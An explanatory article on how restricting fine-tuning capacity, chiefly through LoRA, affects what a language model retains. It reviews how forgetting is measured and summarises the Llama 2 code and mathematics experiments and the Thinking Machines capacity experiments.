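# Restricting fine-tuning capacity: what it preserves of the original model, and at what cost

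## What it means to restrict fine-tuning, and how forgetting is measured

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller set of examples to make it better at a particular job, such as writing code or answering questions about contracts. The same training can make the model worse at things it did well before, which researchers call forgetting. Its scores on unrelated tests may fall, and it may become less truthful or start to comply with harmful requests it used to refuse.

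One common proposal for limiting the damage from fine-tuning is to freeze most of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and train only a few. These methods are called parameter-efficient fine-tuning, or PEFT. Developers adopted them mainly to save memory. Whether they also protect the original model is a separate question, and that protection is easy to measure badly.

### Where the earlier behaviour comes from

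A language model usually goes through two stages of training before anyone adapts it. In pretraining, it learns to predict text from an enormous corpus, and in doing so learns grammar, facts and a good deal of reasoning. In post-training, the developer trains it on example answers, on pairs of better and worse answers, or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Downstream fine-tuning comes next, and a third party often does it. It uses much the same algorithms as post-training, but it can erase what the model learned in post-training as well as in pretraining.

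Models learn refusals, and much of what people mean by honesty, mostly in post-training, though developers differ in how much of this training they do. Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) reviewed the documentation of four model families in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*. Meta filtered unsafe material out of Llama 3's pretraining data, then trained the model in two steps to refuse unsafe prompts without refusing borderline ones. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 for truthfulness and safety after pretraining. Google considered safety when choosing Gemma's post-training data but describes no dedicated safety stage. Mistral released its 7B Instruct model with no safety training.

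"Pretrained behaviours" is therefore a loose phrase. Here it covers whatever the model did immediately before the new fine-tuning, whichever stage put it there.

### Low-rank adaptation

Full fine-tuning allows every weight to change. The most popular alternative is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues, in *LoRA*, introduced in 2021. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices, and LoRA replaces a matrix W with

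W′ = W + (α/r)BA

W is the original matrix, with d rows and k columns, and W′ is the matrix that the fine-tuned model uses. B is a tall, thin matrix with d rows and r columns, and A is a short, wide one with r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and α is a scaling constant that the user picks. Fine-tuning keeps W frozen and trains only B and A, which together make up the adapter. Their product has the same shape as W, but A reduces k inputs to r numbers before B turns them into d outputs, so the adapter can change the matrix in at most r independent directions.

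A 4096 by 4096 matrix, a typical size in a model with seven billion weights, holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B holds 4096 × 16 = 65,536 weights and A holds the same number, so the adapter trains 131,072 weights, or 0.78% as many as the full matrix holds. The adapter's count grows in proportion to the rank, reaching 12.5% at rank 256.

Training begins with B set to zero and A set to small random numbers. The product BA is therefore zero, W′ equals W, and the model at first behaves exactly as the original did. The *LoRA* page in Hugging Face's documentation for the standard software library describes this default as a way to learn new behaviour gradually without much interference. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change, because the training signal that reaches each one is multiplied by the other.

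The factor α/r stops the size of the update from depending mainly on the rank. Many practitioners set α to twice the rank, which makes the factor 2 at every rank. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found in over 3,000 training experiments that LoRA and its variants were much more sensitive to the learning rate (the size of each training step) than to their other settings.

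An adapter's capacity, meaning how much it can change the model, depends on both its rank and which of the model's matrices it is attached to. Hu and colleagues first attached adapters to only two of the matrices in each attention layer, the part of the network that relates words to one another. Practitioners now commonly attach them to every large matrix, so two "rank 16" adapters can differ severalfold in their number of trainable weights.

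### Other ways to restrict the update

LoRA is by far the most common adapter method in practice. Taraghi and colleagues collected 49,982 adapter configurations from Hugging Face's public model repository, and 48,007 of them were LoRA. Most of the evidence on restriction is therefore about LoRA, but the alternatives constrain different things.

*Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (Liu, Tam and colleagues, 2022) introduces IA3, which leaves the matrices unchanged and learns vectors that multiply some of the signals passing between them. IA3 can rescale a signal but cannot combine it with others at that point. It trains about 0.02% of the three billion weights in T0-3B, according to the survey *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023).

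Prompt tuning limits changes to the model's input. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) froze the entire model and trained only a "soft prompt", a sequence of artificial word vectors placed before the user's text. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) proposed P-tuning in *GPT Understands, Too*. It also trains such vectors, but can interleave them with ordinary words. *A Survey on Prompt Tuning* (2025) describes the small extra network that produces these vectors and is trained with them. Both methods leave the original weights unchanged, but can still change the model's behaviour a great deal, much as an ordinary written prompt can.

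Two older approaches need no adapter. The first freezes whole layers and trains the rest, which limits which weights change but not how much they change. The second trains every weight but adds a penalty to the training objective that grows with distance from the original values. Elastic weight consolidation, a well-known version, penalizes changes more heavily for the weights that mattered most to earlier tasks. Unlike LoRA, which restricts the number of directions in which the weights can move but not the distance, this kind of penalty restricts only the distance.

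### Why a low-rank change can still be a large one

The rank of an update is the number of independent directions in which it moves the weights, and it doesn't limit how far they move. Even a rank-one matrix can hold arbitrarily large numbers. In one of GPT-3's attention matrices, Hu and colleagues found that the rank-4 update was larger than the rank-64 update, with a total size (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) of 6.91 compared with 3.57. The rank-4 update also concentrated its change, amplifying directions that were only faintly present in the original matrix by a factor of about 21.5.

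The distance a model's weights move in fine-tuning is a poor guide to how its behaviour changes. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested this by training a small image-recognition network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, fine-tuning it on digits alone, and measuring how far its accuracy on clothing fell. Three measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58% of the variation in forgetting. In some runs the weights moved a long way and the network forgot little, while in others it forgot despite small movements. The experiment gives no evidence on rank as a predictor, since every run produced a full-rank change. But it weakens the case for assuming that a model is much the same because few of its weights changed or because they barely moved.

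### Learning, forgetting and the curve between them

In this literature, learning means improvement on the fine-tuning task, and forgetting means the loss of performance or behaviour that the model had before. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They measured learning on programming problems and school mathematics, and forgetting by the average score on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and elementary science.

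This kind of average can stay the same even when the model forgets a lot. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly both before and after fine-tuning, it may have lost 12 correct answers and gained 12 others. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) therefore counts how many of the questions the model first got right it now gets wrong. Guessing inflates this count, because a question the model first guessed right and later guessed wrong looks like lost knowledge. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) subtracts the changes that chance would produce. In its example, a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70% on four-option questions amounts to only about six points of real forgetting.

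Learning and forgetting tend to rise together, so a method may forget less only because it trains the model less. Developers therefore want to know whether one method forgets less than another *for the same amount learned*, which requires a comparison at matched learning. Researchers train many models with each method and plot each model's score on the new task against its score on the old ones. The outer edge of a method's points is its learning-forgetting frontier, which shows the best retention the method achieves at each level of learning.

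The figures in this table are invented, to show what goes wrong without a frontier.

| Model | Score on new task | Score on earlier tests |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20 | 65 |
| LoRA, at its best learning rate for the new task | 50 | 62 |
| Full fine-tuning, at its best learning rate for the new task | 60 | 55 |
| Full fine-tuning, at a lower learning rate | 50 | 63 |

A study that reported one checkpoint per method would show only the two middle rows, which can't establish whether the low rank protected the model. In those rows, LoRA learned less and forgot less than full fine-tuning. But the last row shows that full fine-tuning with smaller steps reaches the same 50 on the new task as LoRA and scores slightly higher on the earlier tests. If it had scored 57 on those tests instead of 63, LoRA would have had a real advantage, and the two middle rows would have looked the same.

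For this reason, *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) builds its frontiers from every learning rate in a search and from checkpoints saved partway through each run. This procedure can favor a method that gets more runs, because scores are noisy and each run is another chance at a lucky point on the frontier. A fair comparison therefore gives each method a similar search.

Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, adapted models to legal text at several LoRA ranks and found that models trained at lower ranks kept more of their original capabilities but learned less about law. Changing the rank in that experiment moved the model along a trade-off between preservation and learning. Showing that LoRA offers a better trade-off than full fine-tuning would require comparing the most that each method can preserve at each level of learning.

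### KL divergence

Tests of old abilities cover only what someone thought to test. KL divergence compares the outputs of the two models directly. For an input x, write π₀(y|x) for the probability that the original model gives to an output y, and π(y|x) for the fine-tuned model's. Then

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(y|x) log [π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)]

where the sum runs over all possible outputs, and researchers average the result over many inputs. It is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as the fine-tuned model withdraws probability from outputs that the original favoured. If the original answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with 0.1, and fine-tuning makes it an even split, the divergence is about 0.37 (using natural logarithms). Swapping the two models in the formula gives about 0.51, so the direction matters; the version above is the forward one.

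Shenfeld and colleagues found that forward KL, measured only on inputs from the *new* task, predicts forgetting on old ones. It could therefore be used to estimate forgetting without a list of everything the model used to do. Their fit explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small image network and 71% in their language-model experiments. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recommends KL as a practical gauge and cites the 96% figure. *Retaining by Doing* (2025), which covers a different range of models and datasets, reports a correlation of just 0.52, equivalent to about 27% of the variation in a straight-line fit, and found that a larger divergence did not always go with more forgetting. KL is useful as a warning, but a low value does not show that any particular behaviour survived.

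### Capabilities and traits

A capability is something the model can do, such as solve an equation or resolve a pronoun. A trait is a general tendency in how it behaves, such as truthfulness, confidence that matches its accuracy, or refusal of harmful requests. Thede and colleagues distinguish similarly between what a model can do under ideal prompting and what it does by default, and their results show that the default can change while the capability mostly remains. After preference training on legal data, the models largely kept their factual knowledge, but their refusal of unsafe requests weakened by 1.1% in the Qwen family and 7.1% in Llama. By contrast, after training on example answers, Gemma models complied with harmless but incomplete requests 54.9% less than before and increasingly refused them.

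The standard forgetting tests would miss most of this. Biderman and colleagues used three. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday event, WinoGrande whether it can identify the noun a pronoun refers to, and ARC-Challenge whether it can answer school science questions. Scoring compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options, so the model never writes an answer and has no opportunity to admit ignorance or refuse a dangerous request. A model could score perfectly on all three tests and still confidently invent citations.

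Measured forgetting also depends on the starting model. Biderman and colleagues started with the pretrained Llama 2, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests, so it had little refusal behavior to lose. Averaging test scores can also hide a loss. If one of six equally weighted tests measures truthfulness, a 12-point drop on that test lowers the average by only two points.

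## Llama 2 trained on code and mathematics: learning less and forgetting less

The idea that LoRA protects what a model already knows comes largely from a study by Biderman and colleagues, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. Most earlier comparisons had used small models and easy classification tasks, where LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning. Their study trained a larger model on harder tasks, programming and mathematics, and found that LoRA usually learned less than full fine-tuning and usually forgot less. When the two methods were compared at the same amount learned, LoRA forgot less for code but mostly did not for mathematics.

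### The experiment

Every run began with the pretrained Llama-2-7B, which has seven billion weights. The researchers trained it on each subject in two ways.

Continued pretraining gives the model more raw text to predict. The programming text was 20 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Python code from public repositories. The mathematics text came from OpenWebMath, a collection of web pages totaling 14.7 billion tokens. The longest mathematics run also covered 20 billion tokens, so it repeated part of the collection.

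Instruction tuning uses questions paired with good answers, and far less data. The programming set, Magicoder-Evol-Instruct-110K, holds about 73 million tokens of exercises that GPT-4 had made progressively harder. The mathematics set, MetaMathQA, holds 395,000 question-answer pairs that GPT-3.5 derived from the training problems of two standard benchmarks. GPT-3.5 reworded some questions and hid a number in others, so that the model being trained had to work out the number from the answer. The longest of these runs made 16 passes, or epochs, through the data.

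The LoRA models had adapters on every large matrix in the network's 32 layers, at rank 16, 64 or 256, with α set to twice the rank. These adapters had about 40 million, 160 million and 640 million trainable weights respectively, or 0.6%, 2.4% and 9.5% of the model. Even the largest adapter restricts fine-tuning, though fairly loosely.

HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks, measured how well the models learned code. For each task, the model writes a function and automatic tests check whether it works. GSM8K, a set of school word problems, measured how well they learned mathematics. The general score below is the average on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge, and a higher score means less forgetting. Random guessing would score about 33%, and the LoRA models scored about 65% when they had barely begun training.

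The study did not measure truthfulness, calibration or refusals, and it never fine-tuned a chat model, so it can't show whether LoRA protects those traits.

Training usually ends with progressively smaller steps, which improves the final model, so a checkpoint from the middle of a run looks worse than it should. For each length of continued pretraining, Biderman and colleagues therefore resumed training from an earlier checkpoint and shrank the steps over the last fifth of the run. The results for 4 billion and 20 billion tokens both describe finished models, which makes the comparisons more trustworthy than many.

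### Results for equal amounts of training

The table gives scores in percent. The first number in each cell is the score on the new subject (HumanEval or GSM8K), and the second is the general score.

| Method | Code, 20 billion tokens | Code instructions, 4 epochs | Mathematics, 20 billion tokens | Mathematics instructions, 4 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 16.2 / 63.5 | 35.8 / 65.2 | 15.8 / 63.7 | 58.0 / 61.6 |
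| LoRA, rank 64 | 19.6 / 62.6 | 41.7 / 63.2 | 16.3 / 62.7 | 62.4 / 60.8 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 22.4 / 61.7 | 49.8 / 63.1 | 20.2 / 61.6 | 62.5 / 59.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | 26.3 / 54.5 | 47.0 / 51.2 | 29.3 / 61.8 | 64.2 / 59.0 |

LoRA fell furthest behind full fine-tuning in continued pretraining. On mathematics, full fine-tuning doubled the original model's GSM8K score of 14.5%, while LoRA at rank 16 barely improved it after 20 billion tokens. LoRA at rank 256 never scored above 20.3%. On code, LoRA at rank 256 reached 22.4% and full fine-tuning reached 26.3%. After only 4 billion tokens, full fine-tuning was already within one percentage point of LoRA's final score.

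With instruction data, LoRA nearly matched full fine-tuning when the rank was high. The best HumanEval scores were 49.8% at rank 256 and 49.7% for full fine-tuning, effectively a tie because one task is worth 0.6 points. On mathematics, the best scores were 63.4% for LoRA and 64.2% for full fine-tuning. Rank 16 still trailed full fine-tuning on code by more than 11 points after four epochs. One natural explanation is that a small adapter can hold what a model learns from 73 million tokens of instruction data but not from 20 billion tokens of continued pretraining. The learning rate may also have contributed. LoRA did best with much higher learning rates than full fine-tuning on the instruction data, but both methods used the same rate (0.00001) in continued pretraining on code.

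Forgetting differed sharply between code and mathematics. After 20 billion tokens of code, the general score was 54.5% with full fine-tuning and 61.7% with LoRA at rank 256. After 16 epochs of code instructions, it was 41.4% with full fine-tuning, a loss of about three quarters of the model's margin over random guessing. The LoRA models scored 51.7% at rank 256, 51.0% at rank 64 and 60.9% at rank 16. LoRA evidently reduced forgetting but did not prevent it, since the models at the two higher ranks still lost around 14 points after long training.

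Training on mathematics caused little forgetting. After 20 billion tokens, full fine-tuning led rank 256 by at most 0.2 points on the general score. After 16 epochs of mathematics instructions, rank 256 scored 56.7% and full fine-tuning 55.9%. Only rank 16, which had learned the least, scored clearly higher, at 59.6%.

Biderman and colleagues suggested that mathematical text is closer to what the model had already learned because so much of it is ordinary English. A typical OpenWebMath page is a forum thread about the odds of a poker hand. The learning rate may also contribute to the difference in forgetting, since their search favoured a rate for full fine-tuning five times higher on code instructions than on mathematics instructions. But it can't fully explain the difference, because in continued pretraining, full fine-tuning at the same rate for both subjects still caused far more forgetting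 on code.

The amount of training data also predicts forgetting poorly. In full fine-tuning, sixteen passes over the code instructions (about 1.2 billion tokens in total) caused more forgetting than 20 billion tokens of mostly new Python.

### Results for equal amounts of learning

Full fine-tuning had usually learned more by the last checkpoint, so Biderman and colleagues also compared how much each method forgot for a given amount of learning. They concluded that LoRA had the better trade-off on code and full fine-tuning had the better one on mathematics. The next table compares pairs of their models that had learned roughly the same amount.

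| Training data | Method | Length of training | New subject | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | LoRA, rank 256 | 20 billion tokens | 22.4 | 61.7 |
| Code | Full fine-tuning | 4 billion tokens | 21.8 | 59.9 |
| Code instructions | LoRA, rank 256 | 4 epochs | 49.8 | 63.1 |
| Code instructions | Full fine-tuning | 4 epochs | 47.0 | 51.2 |
| Mathematics | LoRA, rank 256 | 16 billion tokens | 20.3 | 62.0 |
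| Mathematics | Full fine-tuning | 4 billion tokens | 22.4 | 62.9 |
| Mathematics instructions | LoRA, rank 256 | 4 epochs | 62.5 | 59.9 |
| Mathematics instructions | Full fine-tuning | 2 epochs | 64.1 | 59.9 |

LoRA compares best with full fine-tuning, by far, when the training data is code instructions. The rank-256 model did at least as well on HumanEval as the fully fine-tuned one and kept about 12 more points of general ability, so a difference in how much the two models learned can't explain why it kept more.

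LoRA does much less well in continued pretraining on code. At the end of training, its general score was 7.2 points higher than that of full fine-tuning, but only 1.8 points higher than that of a fully fine-tuned model with similar programming skill, so most of the apparent protection came from learning less. LoRA also needed five times as much data to reach that level of skill, and no LoRA model came close to the programming score of 26.3% that full fine-tuning eventually reached.

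Full fine-tuning was better than LoRA for continued pretraining on mathematics. With a quarter of the data, it learned slightly more than LoRA and forgot slightly less. At 20 billion tokens, it scored nine points higher on GSM8K, and the general scores were nearly equal.

The two methods performed more similarly when trained on mathematics instructions. At the same general score, full fine-tuning was 1.6 points ahead on GSM8K, or about 21 of the test's 1,319 problems. At lower GSM8K scores, the rank-256 model was slightly ahead. It scored 60.7% on both measures after two epochs, while full fine-tuning after one epoch scored 60.4% on GSM8K and 59.8% on the general tests. These differences are too small to be strong evidence for either method.

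All these frontiers are limited by the use of only one learning rate per method (and per rank for LoRA) in the final comparison. Biderman and colleagues had searched for good rates beforehand by training for two epochs on the instruction data, with LoRA at rank 64. LoRA improved as the rate rose, until training broke down. Its best rates were 0.0005 for code and 0.0002 for mathematics, respectively ten and twenty times the best rates for full fine-tuning. LoRA was also more sensitive to the learning rate: no other rate reached 90% of its best score, whereas full fine-tuning had two acceptable alternatives for code and three for mathematics. In the main runs, the researchers used somewhat lower rates for LoRA and halved those at rank 256 because training became unstable.

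The frontier for full fine-tuning might have looked better if it had included runs at lower learning rates. Liu and colleagues later compared many rates and found full fine-tuning ahead of LoRA, but this was on mathematics data, where full fine-tuning was already ahead in 2024.

### A general instruction dataset

Most people who use LoRA aren't training a model to specialize in Python, so Biderman and colleagues also ran a comparison on Tülu-v2-mix, a collection of about 326,000 examples that includes ordinary conversation, step-by-step reasoning, science questions and code. They tested the models after two, four and six epochs, this time without lowering the learning rate at the end of each run.

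On this data, LoRA lost very little performance compared with full fine-tuning. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades each of 80 short conversations out of ten, the original model scored 2.74 and every fine-tuned model scored between 5.6 and 6.0. All the LoRA models, including those at rank 16, were within one standard error of full fine-tuning. On MMLU, a broad test of 57 academic subjects, every model scored around 50%. Rank mattered a little for mathematics, where the best GSM8K scores were 33.5% at rank 256, 32.4% with full fine-tuning and 28.0% at rank 16.

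Full fine-tuning forgot no more than LoRA if it was stopped early. After two epochs its general score was 66.0%, slightly above the 64.9% to 65.3% of the LoRA models. By six epochs it had dropped to 62.1%, while rank 16 was still at 65.7%. The extra epochs did not improve full fine-tuning's mathematics score, which was already at its highest after two. LoRA took about four epochs to score as high. A developer who stopped each method at its best point would have ended up with two very similar models, and would not have needed LoRA to preserve the original abilities.

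This was the only part of the study that trained a general assistant. The evidence on conversation is weak because chance could strongly affect results from 80 graded dialogues.

### Dropout, weight decay and the variety of answers

LoRA is one of many ways to limit how much training changes a model. Weight decay shrinks the weights slightly toward zero at every step, and dropout switches off a random part of the network's signals so that the model doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA prevented forgetting better than either method.

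That result is weaker evidence than it may appear. Weight decay in full fine-tuning pulls the weights toward zero, not toward their original values, so there is no particular reason to expect it to preserve the model's earlier knowledge. The study did not compare LoRA with two methods that would have been a harder test: a penalty on distance from the original weights, such as elastic weight consolidation, and replay, in which the developer mixes some of the older kind of data into the new training set.

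Fine-tuning can make a model's answers less varied even as its average score improves, so that it produces nearly the same program each time someone asks. The researchers found that LoRA models kept more variety in their solutions to HumanEval tasks than fully fine-tuned models did.

Variety is useful if it helps at least one of several attempts succeed. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model writes n programs for a task and c of them work, then

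pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n, and the final score is the average over all tasks. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen programs fail. If 64 of 256 programs work, pass@1 is 25% and pass@10 is about 95%. A model that writes the same program every time gains nothing from extra attempts.

Biderman and colleagues sampled 256 programs per task from models trained on code instructions for four epochs, using a temperature of 0.8, which makes the model's choices fairly random. They then measured how many tasks were solved by at least one of k programs. LoRA's programs were more varied, but full fine-tuning solved more tasks at every value of k. The gap narrowed once k exceeded 16.

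The same experiment also shows that LoRA's lead over full fine-tuning on HumanEval depends on the sampling temperature. The main results used a temperature of 0.2, at which the model mostly picks its most likely next token. At that setting, LoRA with rank 256 was ahead after four epochs, but at 0.8 the order reversed. It is still approximately true that the two methods learned equally well from code instructions. The 12-point difference in general ability is much too large to be explained by the choice of temperature.

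### Adapter placement and practical costs

The choice of which matrices to adapt mattered more than raising the rank from 16 to 256. Models with adapters on every large matrix did best, followed by those with adapters only on the feed-forward layers (the parts of the network that process each word separately), and then those with adapters only on the attention layers. The researchers also varied α on two datasets. At rank 256, setting α to twice the rank gave the best results on both.

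"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" recommends using LoRA for instruction tuning but not for continued pretraining, adapting all the large matrices, and training for at least four epochs at the highest learning rate that remains stable. It suggests rank 16 as a good default when memory is short. This advice is meant to make learning efficient. If the main concern is forgetting, the highest stable learning rate and a longer run are both questionable choices, as the 16-epoch results on code show.

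The memory savings that make LoRA popular also depend on the setup. With the common Adam optimizer, full fine-tuning of a seven-billion-weight model takes about 112 gigabytes, and using an adapter with 70 million weights reduces this to about 15. Those figures exclude the intermediate results that the network holds in memory while it processes each batch of text. When Biderman and colleagues measured memory use on eight GPUs, LoRA cut the peak by about 40% for small batches but only about 15% for large ones. Training was also about 15% slower than with full fine-tuning, because the adapters add computation.

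### The rank of an unrestricted update

Hu and colleagues designed LoRA on the assumption that fine-tuning needs to change a model in only a few directions. Biderman and colleagues checked what full fine-tuning does when nothing limits its rank. They subtracted the original weights from the fine-tuned ones to get the update, ΔW, and broke it down with a singular value decomposition. This writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, whose sizes σ₁, σ₂, σ₃ and so on run from largest to smallest. They then found the smallest r for which

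(σ₁² + … + σᵣ²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) ≥ 0.9

so that r pieces account for 90% of the update.

Full fine-tuning made high-rank changes. In one 4096 by 4096 attention matrix, the rank r of the change was over 1,500. Across the model trained on Python, the updates had 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA adapter, even at the first checkpoint, after 250 million tokens. The rank grew with further training. It was higher in the feed-forward layers than in attention, and lower in the first and last layers than in the middle of the network.

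Biderman and colleagues offered this as a possible reason why LoRA learned less. It would fit the continued pretraining results, where higher ranks did better, though none matched full fine-tuning. But a high-rank update doesn't prove that the task needs one. Adding a small amount of random noise to a weight matrix also produces a high-rank change with a similar pattern of singular values, and the model learns nothing from it. Nothing in full fine-tuning prevents useless changes in thousands of directions, so much of what it changes may be irrelevant to the new skill. The researchers accepted that low-rank solutions could exist even though full fine-tuning does not usually find them.

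The code-instruction results suggest that such solutions exist for some tasks, since an adapter of rank 256 matched the best HumanEval score of full fine-tuning. The rank of the update also does not seem enough to explain forgetting. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) examined the code and mathematics models that Biderman and colleagues had released, along with several others, and found that an overall measure of rank could not explain the differences in behaviour between LoRA and full fine-tuning.

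## When low-rank training costs nothing: the capacity experiments of Thinking Machines

In the Llama 2 experiments, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on some datasets and fell well short on others. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), by John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, offers a general rule for when each happens. LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning as long as the adapter has enough capacity for the information in the training data. Most post-training datasets are well within that capacity, and in reinforcement learning on mathematics even rank 1 is enough. The lab did not measure forgetting, so the rule does not cover how much of the original model LoRA preserves.

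### One learning curve for many ranks

The lab trained models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families at ranks from 1 to 512 and compared the results with those of full fine-tuning. It searched for the best learning rate in every condition, which the 2024 study had not done. For the supervised runs, it trained for one pass through either Tulu 3, a broad collection of instructions and answers, or part of OpenThoughts 3, which contains long worked solutions to reasoning problems.

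The lab measured learning by log loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Log loss changes smoothly and works for any dataset, unlike the score on a small benchmark such as HumanEval, but it doesn't show how the model behaves when it writes its own answers.

With high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning, the loss followed nearly the same curve, falling linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Lower-rank adapters followed this line at first but left it sooner the lower their rank. They kept improving after that, but each further gain took more data than it would have with full fine-tuning.

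The point at which low-rank training falls behind full fine-tuning depends on how much information the dataset holds and how much the adapter can store. To estimate the information in the dataset, Thinking Machines Lab suggests adding up the log loss over the first pass through the data, which gives an upper limit on the bits needed to memorize it. This usually comes to about one bit per token. For the adapter's capacity, it cites earlier work in which networks trained on synthetic data stored about two bits per weight.

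These figures give a rough check on the Llama 2 results. Twenty billion tokens of Python would hold up to 20 billion bits, while the rank-256 adapter, with 640 million weights, could store only about 1.3 billion, so LoRA fell behind as expected. But the 73 million tokens of code instructions should just about have fitted into the rank-16 adapter, which could store 80 million bits, and it still trailed by 11 points after four epochs. The lab says it can't yet predict accurately where LoRA will fall behind.

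One difficulty is that adapters don't use all the rank they have. In *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping raised the rank from 1 to the full width of the layers in RoBERTa, a small older language model. They measured how many directions the update used by dividing the sum of its squared singular values by the largest squared value. This number grew much more slowly than the rank.

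### Counting bits in reinforcement learning

In the lab's reinforcement learning runs, the model wrote several solutions to each mathematics problem and received a reward for each correct one. Training then made solutions that scored above the average for that problem more likely, and those below it less likely. Llama-3.1-8B reached the same peak accuracy with rank-1 LoRA as with full fine-tuning on two standard sets of problems, within experimental noise.

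Thinking Machines Lab had expected this because of how little information a reward carries. The update from one solution is

G = S · Adv

where S is the direction in weight space that makes the solution more likely, and Adv, the advantage, is how far its reward exceeded the average. S depends only on the current model and on what it happened to write. All the new information about which answers are right therefore comes through Adv, and the update can't contain more of that information than Adv does:

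I(G; R | history) ≤ H(Adv)

Here R is the unknown rule that assigns rewards, I is the information the update gives about R, and H is the entropy of the advantage, or the number of bits needed to record it. A solution graded only as right or wrong supplies at most about one bit, however long it is, while in supervised training a solution of several thousand tokens can supply several thousand bits.

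In one experiment, the lab used about 10,000 problems with 32 solutions each. At one bit per solution, the rewards could provide about 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter on this model has about 3 million weights, so even at one bit per weight it could store nearly ten times that much. The lab makes a similar calculation for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained on 5.3 million solutions, and predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce the result.

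The argument assumes a policy-gradient method with one coarse reward at the end of each solution. A method that graded every token would supply far more information. The argument also assumes that training can find good adapter weights, which storage capacity doesn't guarantee. The figure of 320,000 bits is an upper bound. If every solution to a problem is wrong, for example, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

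The argument is also limited in what it can show about preservation, because it bounds what the model learns about the *reward*, not how much the model changes. Each update moves the weights along S, which contains millions of numbers that reflect what the model happened to write. A run that absorbs very little information about mathematics could therefore still change much else in the model.

Later work supports the claim that reinforcement learning needs little capacity. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing the experiments, reports that a rank-1 adapter on a three-billion-weight model matched the reward curve of full fine-tuning over 500 steps. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) built an adapter in which many matrices share a small set of trainable numbers. With just 13 of these numbers, reinforcement learning raised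 Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, while supervised training reached only 83%.

Those 13 numbers occupy 208 bits, while the rewards in that run could have supplied up to 90,000 bits (7,500 problems, four solutions each, three passes). The model evidently needed to learn very little. Morris and colleagues suggest that it already knew the mathematics and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer solutions. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trainable numbers as Qwen models to perform equally well, and all the tasks were mathematical, so the result may not carry over to skills the model lacks.

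### Costs that a higher rank does not remove

Thinking Machines Lab fitted a formula to learning-rate searches on 14 Llama and Qwen models and found that the best rate for LoRA was 9.8 times that for full fine-tuning. In runs of up to about 100 steps, the ratio seemed closer to 15. Rank had little effect on LoRA's best learning rate, which changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512.

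The factor α/r explains why rank matters so little. The product BA is a sum of r rank-one matrices, so dividing by r turns it into an average. The matrices all start from the same random distribution, so the expected first update is the same at every rank. With α fixed at 32, the lab's learning curves for different ranks were so similar early in training that the researchers suspected a bug.

The lab had no explanation for the tenfold ratio between the best learning rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, traced it to the usual way of setting up an adapter. When they reversed the standard arrangement by starting with A at zero and B random, and did not divide by the rank, the two methods had the same best learning rate.

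The size of the ratio is also uncertain. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested nine models of 0.6 to 32 billion weights and found a typical ratio of about 33. This figure is rough because they tried widely spaced learning rates and the loss barely changed near the best one. They also reduced the learning rate during each run, whereas Thinking Machines Lab kept it constant. Keeping the rate constant did clearly worse at the high rate O'Neill and colleagues recommend for LoRA, which may account for part of the difference.

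Comparisons that give both methods the same learning rate therefore put LoRA at a disadvantage. The mistake is common enough that the *lora primer* in Thinking Machines Lab's customer documentation warns against it. Comparisons among LoRA's variants have a similar problem. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) examined 64 studies of them and found that 46 used a fixed learning rate. When they tuned the rate for standard LoRA and nine variants, the best results were all within one or two percentage points of each other.

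LoRA also falls behind full fine-tuning when the batch, the group of examples the model processes before each update, is large. On 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts 3, LoRA's loss was close to that of full fine-tuning at a batch size of 32, but the gap widened as the batches grew, and a higher rank did not help. The lab suspects that training a product of two matrices is harder than training one matrix directly. Both methods did best with small batches, so a developer who can use them loses little performance by choosing LoRA.

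Small batches are not always best, though. In *Beware of the Batch Size*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained Llama-2-7B on mathematics with LoRA, tuning the learning rate separately for each batch size. Accuracy still varied by more than ten points between batch sizes, and the smallest was not the best. The best size depended on the amount of training data and hardly at all on the rank.

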